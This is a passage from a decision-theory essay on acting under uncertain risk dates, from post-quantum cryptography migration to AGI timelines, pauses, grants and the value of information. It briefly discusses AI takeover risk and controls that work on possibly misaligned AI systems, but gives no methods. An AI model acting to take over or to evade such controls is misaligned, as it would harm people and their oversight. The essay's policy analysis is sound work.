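Computer security already has a rule of this kind. Public-key cryptography protects most internet traffic with mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time, but a large quantum computer could solve some of them. Organisations therefore have to move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses problems that researchers believe even quantum computers cannot solve. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, pointed out that systems meant to keep secrets for a long time must move even sooner than others. His inequality states when there is reason to worry:

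x + y > z

Here x is how long the data must stay secret, y is how long the migration takes, and z is how long until someone can break the current encryption.

The secrecy period adds to the lead time because an adversary can copy encrypted data today and decrypt it later. Suppose an organisation needs ten years of secrecy, takes five years to migrate and faces an attack in year 12. Ten plus five is more than twelve, so it is already too late to protect everything. Data encrypted between year 2 and the end of the migration in year 5 will become readable while it still needs to be secret. The organisation would have had to start migrating three years ago to avoid this.

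The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, gives the same reason for migrating: adversaries may be collecting American data now to decrypt once they have quantum computers. Federal agencies must switch their most valuable systems to post-quantum key establishment, the step in which two computers agree on a secret key, by the end of 2030. They have until the end of 2031 for digital signatures, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Setting the earlier deadline for key establishment fits Mosca's inequality. A stolen message can be decrypted years later, but a forger needs a working attack at the time of the forgery, so x is close to zero for most signatures.

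Mosca's inequality treats z as a single number, which has the same problems as naming one year. Mosca did give probabilities. In 2015 he put the chance that someone would be able to break RSA-2048, a common form of public-key encryption, at one in seven by 2026 and one in two by 2031. An organisation that needed ten years of secrecy and six years to migrate would have been exposed until 2031 even if it had started at once, so it would have had an even chance of losing some of its secrets. Someone who thought being late was nine times as bad as being early would have used the 10th percentile of z, which on Mosca's figures fell before 2026.

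### December 2026

Until recently, most forecasts of z were forecasts of quantum hardware, but AI has added another source of uncertainty. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how researchers used an AI model to find better attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data. Neither attack affected any system in use.

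The next discoveries did concern systems in use. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they said the public faced no immediate threat. But they now plan to move all their systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended, and the most critical parts sooner.

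Three days earlier, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, the US government bodies that lead on cybersecurity, had also found no "immediate and widespread threat" but still called for upgrades. The combination confused people. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

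The lead-time rule shows why both pieces of advice can be right. "No immediate threat" describes today's hazard rate. The expected harm from delay depends on the density of arrival when the migration would finish, several years ahead, and the discoveries are a reason to raise that density. A low hazard today slightly strengthens the case for starting, because it makes the attack less likely to come before the organisation has spent anything.

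Outsiders will find it hard to judge how far the density should rise. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that a discovery affecting algorithms in use was new and valid, but would not say whether the threat involved quantum computers. If an attack needs a quantum computer, z still depends on when someone builds one, though a smaller machine might be enough. If it needs only ordinary computers, z depends on when somebody else finds the same mathematics and makes it practical. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that others could too, although nobody has said publicly whether the two companies found the same ones.

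If an attack can come by either of two independent routes, their hazard rates add. Suppose, with invented figures, that the hazard is 3 percent a year from quantum hardware and 5 percent a year from rediscovery. An organisation with a five-year secrecy period and a five-year migration is exposed for ten years. The chance of an attack in that time is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26 percent, from quantum hardware alone, and 55 percent from both routes. Cutting the migration to six months reduces the combined chance to 36 percent. An instant migration would still leave 33 percent, because an upgrade can't protect messages that an adversary has already copied.

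Delay can also raise the cost of the migration. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes a warning from the National Security Agency (NSA) that an organisation that buys equipment without post-quantum protection may have to replace it early. If K grows by a fraction g each year, the saving from waiting falls to (r + h − g) × K. When costs rise as fast as the discount rate, the saving in interest disappears. Compressing several years of work into a few months may also cost more than doing it steadily, though a software company can probably compress the work more easily than a power utility with thousands of old devices in the field.

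Differences like these may be one reason governments did not all copy the companies' dates. The NCSC responded to the American advisory by pointing organisations to its existing timelines. Its target for the most important work remained January 1, 2031, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice*. In the United States, the June order gave agencies until 2035 to finish everything, while the NSA now advised the operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up immediately. For systems that cannot move yet, the NSA suggested larger versions of existing algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap, which makes sense when full protection might come too late.

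The companies know what they found, so their haste is evidence about z, though not conclusive. AI companies hold secrets that foreign states want badly, so their L is unusually large, and a company that has just warned everyone else would look foolish if it kept to its old schedule. A hospital should treat their date as a reason to revise its own forecast, then redo the calculation with its own costs. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, likewise called for a faster transition and asked cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections.

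There is also some doubt about the remedy, because in November Anthropic had published a theoretical quantum attack on structured lattices, the mathematics behind several of NIST's post-quantum standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of outside cryptographers, found that attacking those standards this way would take vastly more computation than the best attacks already known. But the group expected the attack to improve and could not rule out that the improvements would eventually matter. NIST remained confident in its standards, and the weaknesses announced in December do not affect them.

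If the protection has a probability p of working, the expected loss it averts is p × L, which reduces the left side of the start rule. In the example with a 5 percent hazard and a three-year lead time, starting now remains better as long as p is above 1.0/3.7, or 27 percent. Nobody in the lattice debate has suggested odds that low, so doubts about the new standards are a weak reason to keep using the old ones. CIRG advised organisations to continue the transition, to combine schemes that rest on different mathematics and to build systems that let them replace a scheme quickly. Being able to replace a scheme quickly would shorten the lead time of the next migration.

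### Russell's asteroid

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues against the common view that it is too early to do anything about advanced AI if it is decades away. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, he argues, nobody would wait until 2068 to start looking for a solution, because nobody can know in advance how long a solution will take.

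The urgency in Russell's example comes from not knowing how long a mission to deflect the asteroid would take, rather than from the arrival date. If engineers knew for certain that the mission would take exactly ten years, the rational plan, on these assumptions, would be to start in 2059. At a discount rate of 5 percent, waiting from 2026 until 2059 would cut the present value of a cost of 10 to about 1.9 and lose nothing.

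The rule for balancing the losses from acting early and late also applies here. Subtracting an uncertain lead time from an arrival date gives an uncertain latest safe start date, and the planner should start when the chance of having already passed it reaches E / (E + U). If the mission has a one in ten chance of taking more than 30 years, and lateness does nine times as much harm as earliness, work should begin in 2039. Losing a civilisation is far more than nine times as bad as wasting some engineering, so work should begin much earlier, probably at once. The analogy succeeds as a reply to "it is decades away, so ignore it".

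The asteroid analogy fits AI less well in its assumption about the date. Astronomers can calculate an orbit, whereas AI forecasters disagree by decades about an event they don't all define the same way. This uncertainty can make the case for starting early stronger than Russell's, because someone whose median for dangerous AI is 2069 may still think there is a one in ten chance of it by 2035. But the asteroid is certain to do enormous harm unless someone deflects it, and many of the people Russell is arguing with doubt that AI will. If the danger has only a probability q of being real, L must be multiplied by q as well. In the 5 percent example, starting now is worthwhile only if q × p is more than 27 percent, so someone sceptical of both the danger and the remedy could reasonably wait.

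The analogy also assumes that people know roughly what a remedy would look like. For asteroids they do, because in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. An early push needs less force than a late one, because the change of course has longer to build up. Nobody has tested an equivalent for an AI system far more capable than people. In 2015 the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His comparison is strongest as an argument against building detailed protections for machines whose design nobody knows yet.

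It is a weaker argument against research into what would work. Research has to come first, and it has its own cost and a lead time that is usually much less predictable than the time needed to install a finished product. NIST called for candidate post-quantum algorithms in 2016 and published its first finished standards in 2024. Those eight years are additional to the y in Mosca's inequality, which counts only the time an organisation needs to adopt a remedy that already exists. If NIST had waited until someone could name the year of the attack, the companies that hurried to migrate in December 2026 would have had no agreed standard to migrate to.

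## Which choices depend on the date and which do not

NIST could start looking for post-quantum algorithms without knowing whether a practical attack was ten or thirty years away, because starting made sense in either case. Other choices depend on which forecast the decision maker believes.

A choice depends on the timing forecast only if plausible forecasts fall on both sides of its decision threshold, the probability at which the best option changes. Suppose a measure costs C and prevents a loss of L if the event arrives during the period the measure covers. The measure is worthwhile when the probability of arrival in that period is above C/L. If it costs 5 and prevents a loss of 100, the threshold is 5 percent. Two forecasters who put the probability at 10 percent and 60 percent should both take the measure, so their disagreement doesn't affect the choice. If the measure cost 30, the threshold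 would be 30 percent, and only the second forecaster should take it.

The relevant period depends on the choice. A legislator choosing between a quick bill and a slow one needs to know the chance that the risk arrives before the slow one takes effect, and can ignore the median forecast. The test also needs to include all plausible forecasts, because people who leave out the ones they dislike will conclude that hardly any choices depend on the date.

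### Five choices in December 2026

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to start a two-year master's degree in public policy in January 2027. The degree would make her 40 percent more effective in each year of work after it, but this advantage would disappear after 2036. Count each year of work without the degree as 1. If nothing interrupts her career, ten years of work without the degree are worth 10, and eight years with it are worth 11.2. If AI makes her work irrelevant at the end of 2028, the degree is worth nothing, while two years of work would have been worth 2. If these are the only two possibilities, she should skip the degree when the chance of early arrival is above 1.2/3.2, or 37.5 percent.

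Forecasters disagree about which side of that line the world is on. Ord gave transformative AI about a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2029. The AI Futures Project gave TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, assuming no slowdown. Its figure for the end of 2028 would be higher. The two forecasts cover slightly different events, but the choice clearly depends on the date.

The table applies the test to other choices, using 10 percent and 60 percent as the plausible chances of arrival by the end of 2028. All the thresholds except the one for the degree are invented.

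| Choice | Threshold | Best option at 10 percent | Best option at 60 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree or job | 37.5% | Degree | Job |
| Grant to train new researchers or to expand an existing team | 30% | Train | Expand |
| Ordinary statute or emergency route | 20% | Ordinary | Emergency |
| Write an emergency plan or not | 1% | Write it | Write it |
| Pause or not, if a pause costs 1% of the loss it prevents | 1% | Pause | Pause |
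| Pause or not, if a pause costs 25% of the loss it prevents | 25% | No pause | Pause |

The date a risk arrives affects which grant a donor should make more than whether to make one. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, wants donors to support grassroots groups within weeks rather than months, but admits that moving money and turning it into results both take time. A donor who expects the risk to arrive early should therefore favour groups that already have staff.

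The date also affects the form of a statute. California bills usually take effect in the January after they pass. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that anything that has to work within 6 to 12 months needs an urgency clause, which takes a two-thirds vote, or another vehicle such as the budget or an executive order. Winning two-thirds of the votes may mean weakening the bill, which is worth doing only if time is short. California's mandatory registry of AI auditors, for example, does not start until 2029, so it will come too late to help with the automation of AI research if that happens in 2027.

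An emergency plan is different because drafting one takes only a few people's time. After a serious AI incident, Congress might be willing to pass a much more ambitious bill than those it is now considering, and ethanelasky (2026), in *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, wants advocates to have a text ready. If somebody keeps the text up to date, it will be as useful in 2035 as in 2027.

Whether the date affects someone's decision about a pause depends on how much harm they think a pause would do. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers the stakes of overregulating AI minuscule compared with those of underregulating it, which implies a very low threshold for pausing. Someone who thinks a pause would seriously delay new medicines, or let a hostile country take the lead, has a higher threshold and needs the forecast to decide. Two people who agree on the date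 can therefore disagree about whether it matters.

Colbourn (2026), in *AI Risk timelines*, proposes that the deadline for a treaty banning superintelligent AI should be the year by which AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving. In January he put that year at 2026. Under the rule for balancing early and late errors, 10 percent is right if being late is nine times as bad as being early. Colbourn believes that all life on Earth is at stake, which would justify a far lower figure, so he seems to have chosen 10 percent because it is memorable, not because he calculated it.

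### The case that dates matter little

Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, argued in *Why AGI timeline research discourse might be overrated* (2022) that most of what people need to do about AI is the same for any reasonable AGI date. He granted that AGI in one year and AGI in a hundred years call for different actions. Between those extremes, he thought AI was already alarming enough that people should, as quickly as possible, assess the risks of AI systems more rigorously, bring competent people into companies and governments, and get serious regulation started.

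Brundage was probably right about the items on his list, but a measure can be worth taking no matter when AGI arrives and still not be the best use of the next year. A reply to his essay on the Effective Altruism Forum compared the strategies that would suit AGI before and after 2030. If AGI comes early, one of a few existing companies will probably build it, so advocates should focus on those companies and on senior researchers. If it comes later, governments and Chinese companies are more likely to be competing to build it, and advocates would have time to recruit students, build a community of safety researchers in China and work with national governments. Talent is too scarce to do all of this at once, so the date helps decide what comes first.

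One objection to that comparison is that it treats forecasts as single dates. Moving the median of a broad distribution by two years changes the chance that the risk arrives before any given year by only a few percentage points, so people whose medians differ slightly should seldom follow very different strategies.

The date also affects how much to spend. In the comments on Brundage's essay, Carl Shulman observed that some projects, such as funding a preferred AI company, could use billions of dollars. If the chance of AGI within ten years doubles, the amount worth paying for a project that only helps in that case doubles too. The best amount therefore changes with every revision of the forecast, not at a single threshold. Brundage replied that he would probably mention this as a prominent counterexample if he rewrote the essay. Shulman added that dates affect projects outside AI as well.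 A technology that needs 30 years to have any effect loses more than half its importance for someone whose median forecast for AGI is 20 years away.

johnswentworth (2022), in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, gave the argument a number. He estimated that alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, could implement, test and deploy their best current idea in about 18 months. If they have longer than that, they should improve their basic understanding and look for better ideas, whether AGI is 10 years away or 100. For recruitment he put the limit at about five years, since a brilliant beginner might need three to five years of study before contributing much.

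Some readers replied that the date is evidence about what the first dangerous systems will look like. Systems that arrive soon will probably resemble today's models, but later ones may have a different architecture, and research into the inner workings of today's models may not help explain them. johnswentworth answered that researchers should then study which architecture will come first. Studying that directly would be better if they could do it, but in the meantime the date is some evidence.

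Another reader said that policy workers do use dates to set their priorities. johnswentworth asked for examples and considered the extreme one of buying up the world's AI chip companies. He expected new companies to replace them within about five years, so the plan would make sense only if AGI were closer than that. But his reasoning implies that dates matter within those five years. The median forecasts of the AI Futures Project and Ord now fall on opposite sides of the 18-month threshold, so the reasoning in the 2022 post supports the opposite of its title.

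The leader of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for an indefinite pause in frontier AI development, goes further than Brundage, arguing that the danger has been too high and too close for years, and that a plan that changes with every new forecast is too fragile to be worth pursuing. The leader also complains that people abandon good projects that would peak in 2029 for quicker and worse ones, as if work counted only if it was finished by the median date. The complaint about medians is justified, because half of the probability lies after the median. But a plan whose value depends on the forecast can still be worth considering. The master's degree, for example, is sensible under one forecast and poor under another. Campaigners for a pause face such a choice too when they decide whether to spend the next year training volunteers or lobbying.

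### Deadlines as a way to persuade

Brundage's experience at OpenAI gave him another reason to think forecasts were overrated. He and his colleagues had correctly expected AI to get much better at handling language and generating images between 2020 and 2022, but this did not help them prepare much. They still had to analyse each system once it existed and inform people who had ignored the forecasts. He also doubted that better forecasts would persuade people whom the existing evidence had not persuaded.

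Brundage later changed his mind. In October 2024, he wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that most policymakers won't act unless they see a situation as urgent, so if it is urgent, someone has to give them a credible explanation of why. Two months later, in *Time's Up for AI Policy*, he urged people who could help to do so within months instead of planning several years ahead. He wanted comprehensive AI regulation in the United States by the end of 2025. Congress was still considering its bills in November 2026.

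A forecast can affect whether a policy is adopted even when the policy's merits do not depend on the date. For example, legislators might approve an audit law only under a deadline. This effect is a weaker reason to forecast dates precisely, since "within a few years" may create as much urgency as a median estimate.

In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026), Nikola Jurkovic makes the strongest recent argument that dates change what people should do. He thinks the median date for superintelligence, without a slowdown, may be early 2028. If the leading company then fails to solve alignment, avoiding catastrophe would in many cases require a pause or aggressive pacing (a deliberate and drastic slowing of AI progress) within the next 6 to 12 months. Most people doing nontechnical AI safety work are pursuing plans that will not produce results by then. Jurkovic wants them to press AI companies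 to slow down without waiting for governments, or to lobby California. He would add lobbying in Washington if, within six months, there is an incident roughly ten times as severe as an earlier one involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Brundage said in 2022 that this kind of example would change his view, although he had always accepted that dates matter at the extreme, and a one-year horizon is close to it. The example applies only to people who find the early date plausible. California's legislative calendar is another obstacle, because an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect after Jurkovic's deadline.

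Jurkovic's own forecasts also show the risk of reorganising everything around the most recent one. The original version of *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* gave a median of 2027 for AGI. By February 2026 Jurkovic had moved it to the end of 2029, and in November he moved it back to about the end of 2027. Someone who followed each revision might have started a three-year project in the spring and dropped it in the autumn. However, Jurkovic's advice does not require certainty about 2027, because someone who gives early arrival a modest probability might still work on that scenario if there is much more to gain in it.

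### Weighting dates by influence

A person deciding what to work on cares about the difference the work would make, which varies with the arrival date:

value of a plan = Σ P(t) × D(t)

P(t) is the timing forecast, as before, and D(t) is the difference the plan would make if the event arrived at date t. Suppose someone gives early arrival a 20 percent chance and late arrival 80 percent. Suppose also that a plan for early arrival would do six times as much good if the event came early as a plan for late arrival would if it came late. If we count the late plan's benefit as 1, the early plan is worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 and the late plan 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so this person should put more effort into the early plan even though early arrival is less likely.

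Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) examines the assumption, which people often make, that early dates offer more influence, or leverage, because fewer people are working on the problem and the danger is greater. It compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. A later date leaves time for money, expertise and understanding to grow. The effective altruism community has historically grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. At that rate, its resources would be roughly two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027.

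The leverage of someone trying to prevent AI takeover also depends on how good the future would be if they succeeded. The researchers expected a sudden arrival in 2027 to make it easier for a few people to seize power, and a late arrival to give authoritarian states more influence. Two of them separately estimated the value of a future without takeover, and both put it highest for arrival in 2035. One estimate was 29 percent above the 2027 case and the other 54 percent. By these estimates, a person choosing between equally probable dates should focus on 2027 only if they could reduce takeover risk about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in that case as in the 2035 case.

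The estimates are very rough. They differ about fivefold in absolute terms for 2027, and in one of them the factors listed for 2045 multiply to 0.16 rather than the stated 0.14. The researchers thought they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. Their more useful finding is that leverage depends on the kind of work. Experienced researchers and policy staff who can start now may do the most good by preparing for early dates. Donors probably have more leverage nearer 2035, because spending tens of billions of dollars usefully takes time. People who want to improve a future in which AI does not take over should tentatively plan for even later dates, because such a future is more likely if the date is late.

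A related proposal replaces the date of AGI with the dates of the decisions that will shape its effects. Some of those decisions come before AI research is automated and many come after. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, gave full automation of AI research a 25 percent chance by September 2028 and 50 percent by March 2031, but thought that only about 15 percent of the important decisions, weighted by importance, would come before 2029. Multiplying each period's share by the influence a person could have in it, then rescaling to 100 percent, gives the distribution of decision importance, adjusted for leverage:

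| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The proposal's worked example is the master's degree described earlier. If the student takes the degree, she loses her influence before 2029, has 40 percent more from 2029 to 2036, and has the same amount afterwards as she would have had without it. Without the adjustment for leverage, she gains 40 percent of 45, which is 18, and loses 15, so she should enrol. With the adjustment, she gains about 17 and loses 44, so she should take the job.

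The factor of 3 is a crude estimate based on answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 survey of one organisation's staff. But the student doesn't need to know it precisely, because the job is the better choice if her leverage before 2029 is more than 1.2 times her leverage in the following years (15 × 1.2 = 18). Forethought's adjustment for the value of the future would cut the factor from 3 to about 2, which is still well above 1.2. If she instead plans to work on improving a future without AI takeover, the factor might be below 1.2, and the degree could be the better choice. Her decision depends at least as much on what she wants to work on as on when AGI arrives.

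### Planning without agreed probabilities

Weighting by influence requires even more guesses than a forecast does. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the American policy research institute RAND, describes a way to plan without first agreeing on probabilities. The method, robust decision making, is meant for deep uncertainty, where people do not know or cannot agree on how the world works, how likely each future is or how to value the outcomes.

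The analysts begin with a plan that somebody already favours. They build a computer model and test the plan in hundreds or thousands of scenarios, each with a different combination of assumptions. They then identify the conditions under which the plan does badly, change it to protect against them, and test it again. When RAND researchers did this for a water agency in Southern California, they found that its plan was most vulnerable if the climate became drier, less water arrived from outside the region, and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency could prepare for that combination without first settling how likely it was.

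Analysts often compare plans by their regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a scenario than the best available plan for that scenario. An example with invented losses shows how this works for an uncertain arrival date:

| Plan | Arrival within 2 years | Arrival in 2 to 10 years | Later or never | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build institutions slowly | 90 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Run a crash programme | 50 | 45 | 40 | 30 |
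| Do half of each | 65 | 38 | 22 | 15 |

Building institutions slowly loses 90 if the risk arrives within two years, compared with 50 for a crash programme, so its regret in that case is 40. Doing half of each is not the best plan in any column, but it is never more than 15 worse than the best.

Choosing the plan with the smallest maximum regret gives a far-fetched scenario as much weight as a likely one, so anyone who can add a scenario to the table can change the result. Robust decision making partly avoids this problem by considering probabilities at the end. Once the analysts know that slow institution-building fails when arrival is early, they can ask how likely early arrival would have to be to justify a different plan. If the remaining probability is split equally between the two later columns, the slow plan is best when the chance of arrival within two years is below 29 percent, half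 of each plan is best between 29 and 45 percent, and the crash programme is best above 45 percent. People with different forecasts then need to agree only on which of these ranges the chance falls in.

The method depends on having a reasonably accurate model. Engineers understand how water moves through pipes and aquifers much better than anyone understands how governments would react to superhuman AI. A thousand scenarios from one model of AI policy would share that model's mistakes. Searching for vulnerabilities may still be useful without running a model, since planners have to ask what would make their plan fail. They may find that the arrival date matters less than other factors, such as whether companies let auditors in.

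### What two opposing groups could agree on

Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* tests how much people agree on policy when they disagree about dates. It grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and found none. The essay lists eleven points of agreement. Besides the policies on audits and government expertise, both groups accept that nobody has solved alignment. They therefore want companies to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and to have controls that work even if alignment fails. Both also think the spread of AI products through the economy is generally good.

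The two groups agreed on these policies even though their dates for strong AGI were decades apart, but their forecasts were close for the period that most of the policies concern. Both thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 and that the world would look much the same until then. They also agreed that if strong AGI did arrive within a decade, its effects would not be normal. The essay shows that people can agree about policy for the next few years while disagreeing about the 2030s. It is weaker evidence about people who disagree over whether 2027 will be an ordinary year, as the two groups may now that the *AI 2027* team has shortened its forecasts.

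The agreed policies also impose a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent. People who don't believe in superintelligence can still want whistleblowers protected, because companies can hide ordinary dangers too. None of the eleven points would hold AI development back for long. The *AI 2027* team's own proposal, published in July 2026, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040 and spreading power across more companies and countries, as Axios reported. Both the proposal and the joint essay called for more transparency from AI companies, but the delay went well beyond anything in the essay. A delay that long would be a heavy burden, so the threshold for supporting it is higher, and the two groups' forecasts probably lie on opposite sides of that threshold.

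People can also agree by being less specific. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) identifies two things humanity needs in order to benefit from AI: arrangements that let people live alongside AI and keep meaningful control over their lives, and enough international stability to build those arrangements. Supporters of a race and of a pause could both accept these aims, but they would still have to argue over which policy achieves them.

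### What robustness costs

A policy worth adopting whenever a risk arrives may still not be enough if the risk arrives soon. Better audits would help if powerful AI arrived in 2030 or 2040, and would help a little if it arrived next year, but few people who expect it next year think audits would be enough. If governments adopt only the measures that everyone supports, they will have prepared for the later dates but not much for the earliest one.

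Robust plans also perform somewhat worse than the best plan for a given forecast. In the table of invented losses, a planner who puts the chance of arrival within two years at 10 percent, and splits the rest equally, expects to lose 27 by building institutions slowly and 33.5 by doing half of each, a difference of 6.5. At 60 percent, the crash programme has an expected loss of 47 and half of each has 51, a difference of 4. Planners who trust their forecast should not accept this extra loss. Those who are unsure which forecast is right may think it reasonable, because using the crash programme in the 10 percent case, or the slow plan in the 60 percent case, would give them an expected loss about 15 higher than the best plan.

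Sometimes no robust option exists, usually because carrying out half of a plan achieves much less than half of its benefit. Half a master's degree is worth little to an employer. A pause that covers only half of the leading companies may let the other half overtake them. Suppose splitting the effort in the table produced losses of 85, 44 and 38 because neither half was big enough to work. The largest regret from splitting would then be 35, worse than the crash programme's 30, and every plan would do badly in at least one case.

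Irreversible choices create the same problem. The forum reply to Brundage suggested that advocates who expect AGI soon should avoid publicising its dangers, in case governments join the race, while those with longer timelines could publicise them more freely. Advocates cannot undo publicity once people have heard it. Grace thinks that involving the public is not very dangerous. If she is right, there is no conflict, but advocates who disagree with her have to choose whether to publicise the dangers.

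A large group can sometimes hedge where a person cannot. One student can take the degree while another takes the job, and a foundation can pay for both a lobbying campaign this winter and a training programme that will produce its first researchers in 2029. This works only when the two efforts do not undermine each other. A government deciding whether to halt frontier AI development cannot have someone else in the country make the opposite choice. If its advisers' forecasts fall on both sides of the threshold, it must decide which to believe, or how much weight to give each, before deciding whether to halt development.

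## What a better forecast is worth

If a government's advisers disagree about a probability that its choice depends on, it can pay for more evidence before choosing. Forecasting takes money and time, so the government needs some idea of what a better forecast would be worth. In decision analysis, the value of information is the expected gain from choosing after learning something instead of before. A forecast that could not change any choice has no value in this sense, however accurate it is.

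### Perfect and imperfect information

Let loss(a, t) be the total loss from act a if the event arrives at date t, including the cost of the act. A planner who must choose now takes the act with the smallest expected loss. A planner who will learn the date first can take the best act for that date. The value of perfect information is the difference between the two expected losses:

minₐ Σ P(t) × loss(a, t) − Σ P(t) × minₐ loss(a, t)

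Here minₐ means the smallest value among the available acts. In the first term the planner chooses one act for all dates, and in the second the planner chooses an act for each date.

Real studies do not reveal the date. They produce a signal s, such as a benchmark result, which changes the probability of each date from P(t) to P(t | s). The value of this imperfect information is

minₐ Σ P(t) × loss(a, t) − Σ P(s) × [minₐ Σ P(t | s) × loss(a, t)]

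The planner finds the best act for each signal the study might produce, then averages the resulting losses. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) called this preposterior analysis, because the analyst does it before the study but uses the probabilities that would hold afterwards. The book treated the cost of the study as a separate item, which works if the analyst can measure it in the same unit as the other consequences. The unit need not be money. A clinic director considering further tests of a new drug could count patients cured, both in the trial and after the final decision.

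Suppose a crash programme costs 30 and always averts a loss of 100, while an ordinary programme costs 10 and averts the loss only if the risk arrives late. The crash programme's total cost is always 30, and the ordinary programme's expected total cost is 10 + 100p, where p is the chance of early arrival. The two are equal at the decision threshold, where p is 20 percent.

At the threshold, where the chance of early arrival is 20 percent, a planner who has to choose now expects to lose 30 with either response. A planner who knew the date would lose 30 if arrival were early and 10 if it were late, an average of 14, so perfect information is worth 16. If the chance of early arrival is 50 percent, the planner would run the crash programme anyway, and knowing the date would save 20 in the half of cases where arrival is late, so it is worth 10. At 90 percent, it is worth only 2.

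Suppose the planner can only get a study that is right 80 percent of the time, whether arrival is early or late. If p is 20 percent, the chance that the study gives a warning is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 32 percent. Half of those warnings are correct, so a warning raises p to 50 percent, and the planner runs the crash programme and loses 30. Without a warning, p falls to 5.9 percent, and the ordinary programme has an expected loss of 15.9. Weighted by the chance of each result, the average loss is 20.4, so the study is worth 9.6.

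| Chance of early arrival | Best programme without more information | Value of perfect information | Value of the 80 percent study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Ordinary | 4 | 0 |
| 10% | Ordinary | 8 | 2.8 |
| 20% | Either | 16 | 9.6 |
| 35% | Crash | 13 | 4.8 |
| 50% | Crash | 10 | 0 |
| 90% | Crash | 2 | 0 |

Both values peak at the threshold of 20 percent, where the crash programme and the ordinary one are equally good. The planner is most uncertain at 50 percent, but the study is worth nothing there. A warning would raise p to 80 percent and no warning would lower it to 20 percent, so the planner may as well run the crash programme whatever the result. The study is also worth nothing below about 6 percent, because even a warning would not justify the crash programme.

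If a study is free and causes no harmful delay, a planner loses nothing by looking at it. *Sequential Decisions* includes a basic theorem that looking at the study before choosing is strictly better whenever the result might change the choice. The planner in the table who refuses the study at 50 percent would be right to do so only because studies cost money or cause harmful delay.

### Which uncertainty to reduce

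In *Information Value Theory* (1966; reprinted in Howard and Matheson, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, 1984), Ronald Howard imagined paying a perfect clairvoyant to resolve an uncertainty. No real study of the same uncertainty can be worth more than the clairvoyant's answer, so a decision maker can quickly reject any study that costs more than that answer is worth, an amount called the value of perfect information.

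Howard's example was a company bidding for a contract. Its cost of doing the work could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with all values in each range equally likely. The company's best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing its own cost in advance would add 1/96 to that, while knowing the rival bid would add 27/96. The rival bid has only twice the range, but knowing it is worth 27 times as much because the company could then bid just below it. Knowing its own cost would not tell the company what bid would win.

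People who are uncertain about when AI will arrive may therefore gain more from evidence about which safeguards work than from evidence about dates. Each kind of evidence can also make the other more useful. In Howard's example, knowing both quantities is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values. Similarly, a government that learns AI will arrive early can do little with that information if it doesn't know what would help.

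Comparing studies across government departments is also difficult because analysts sometimes measure the value of information as the expected gain in utility and sometimes as the highest price worth paying for it. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* proves that the two measures are guaranteed to rank studies the same way across different decisions only if the decision maker is risk-neutral. Few governments are risk-neutral about catastrophes. A finance ministry choosing between a study for the labour ministry and one for a security agency would do better to ask each the most it would pay for its study.

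### A funder's spending schedule

Philanthropists face a version of the choice between a crash programme and an ordinary one. Spending quickly will leave them little money if AI arrives late, but saving may leave them unprepared if it arrives early. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk, about $4 billion in the main case. Each year the funder decides how much to spend on safety research and how much on gaining influence over AI developers, and the unspent money grows.

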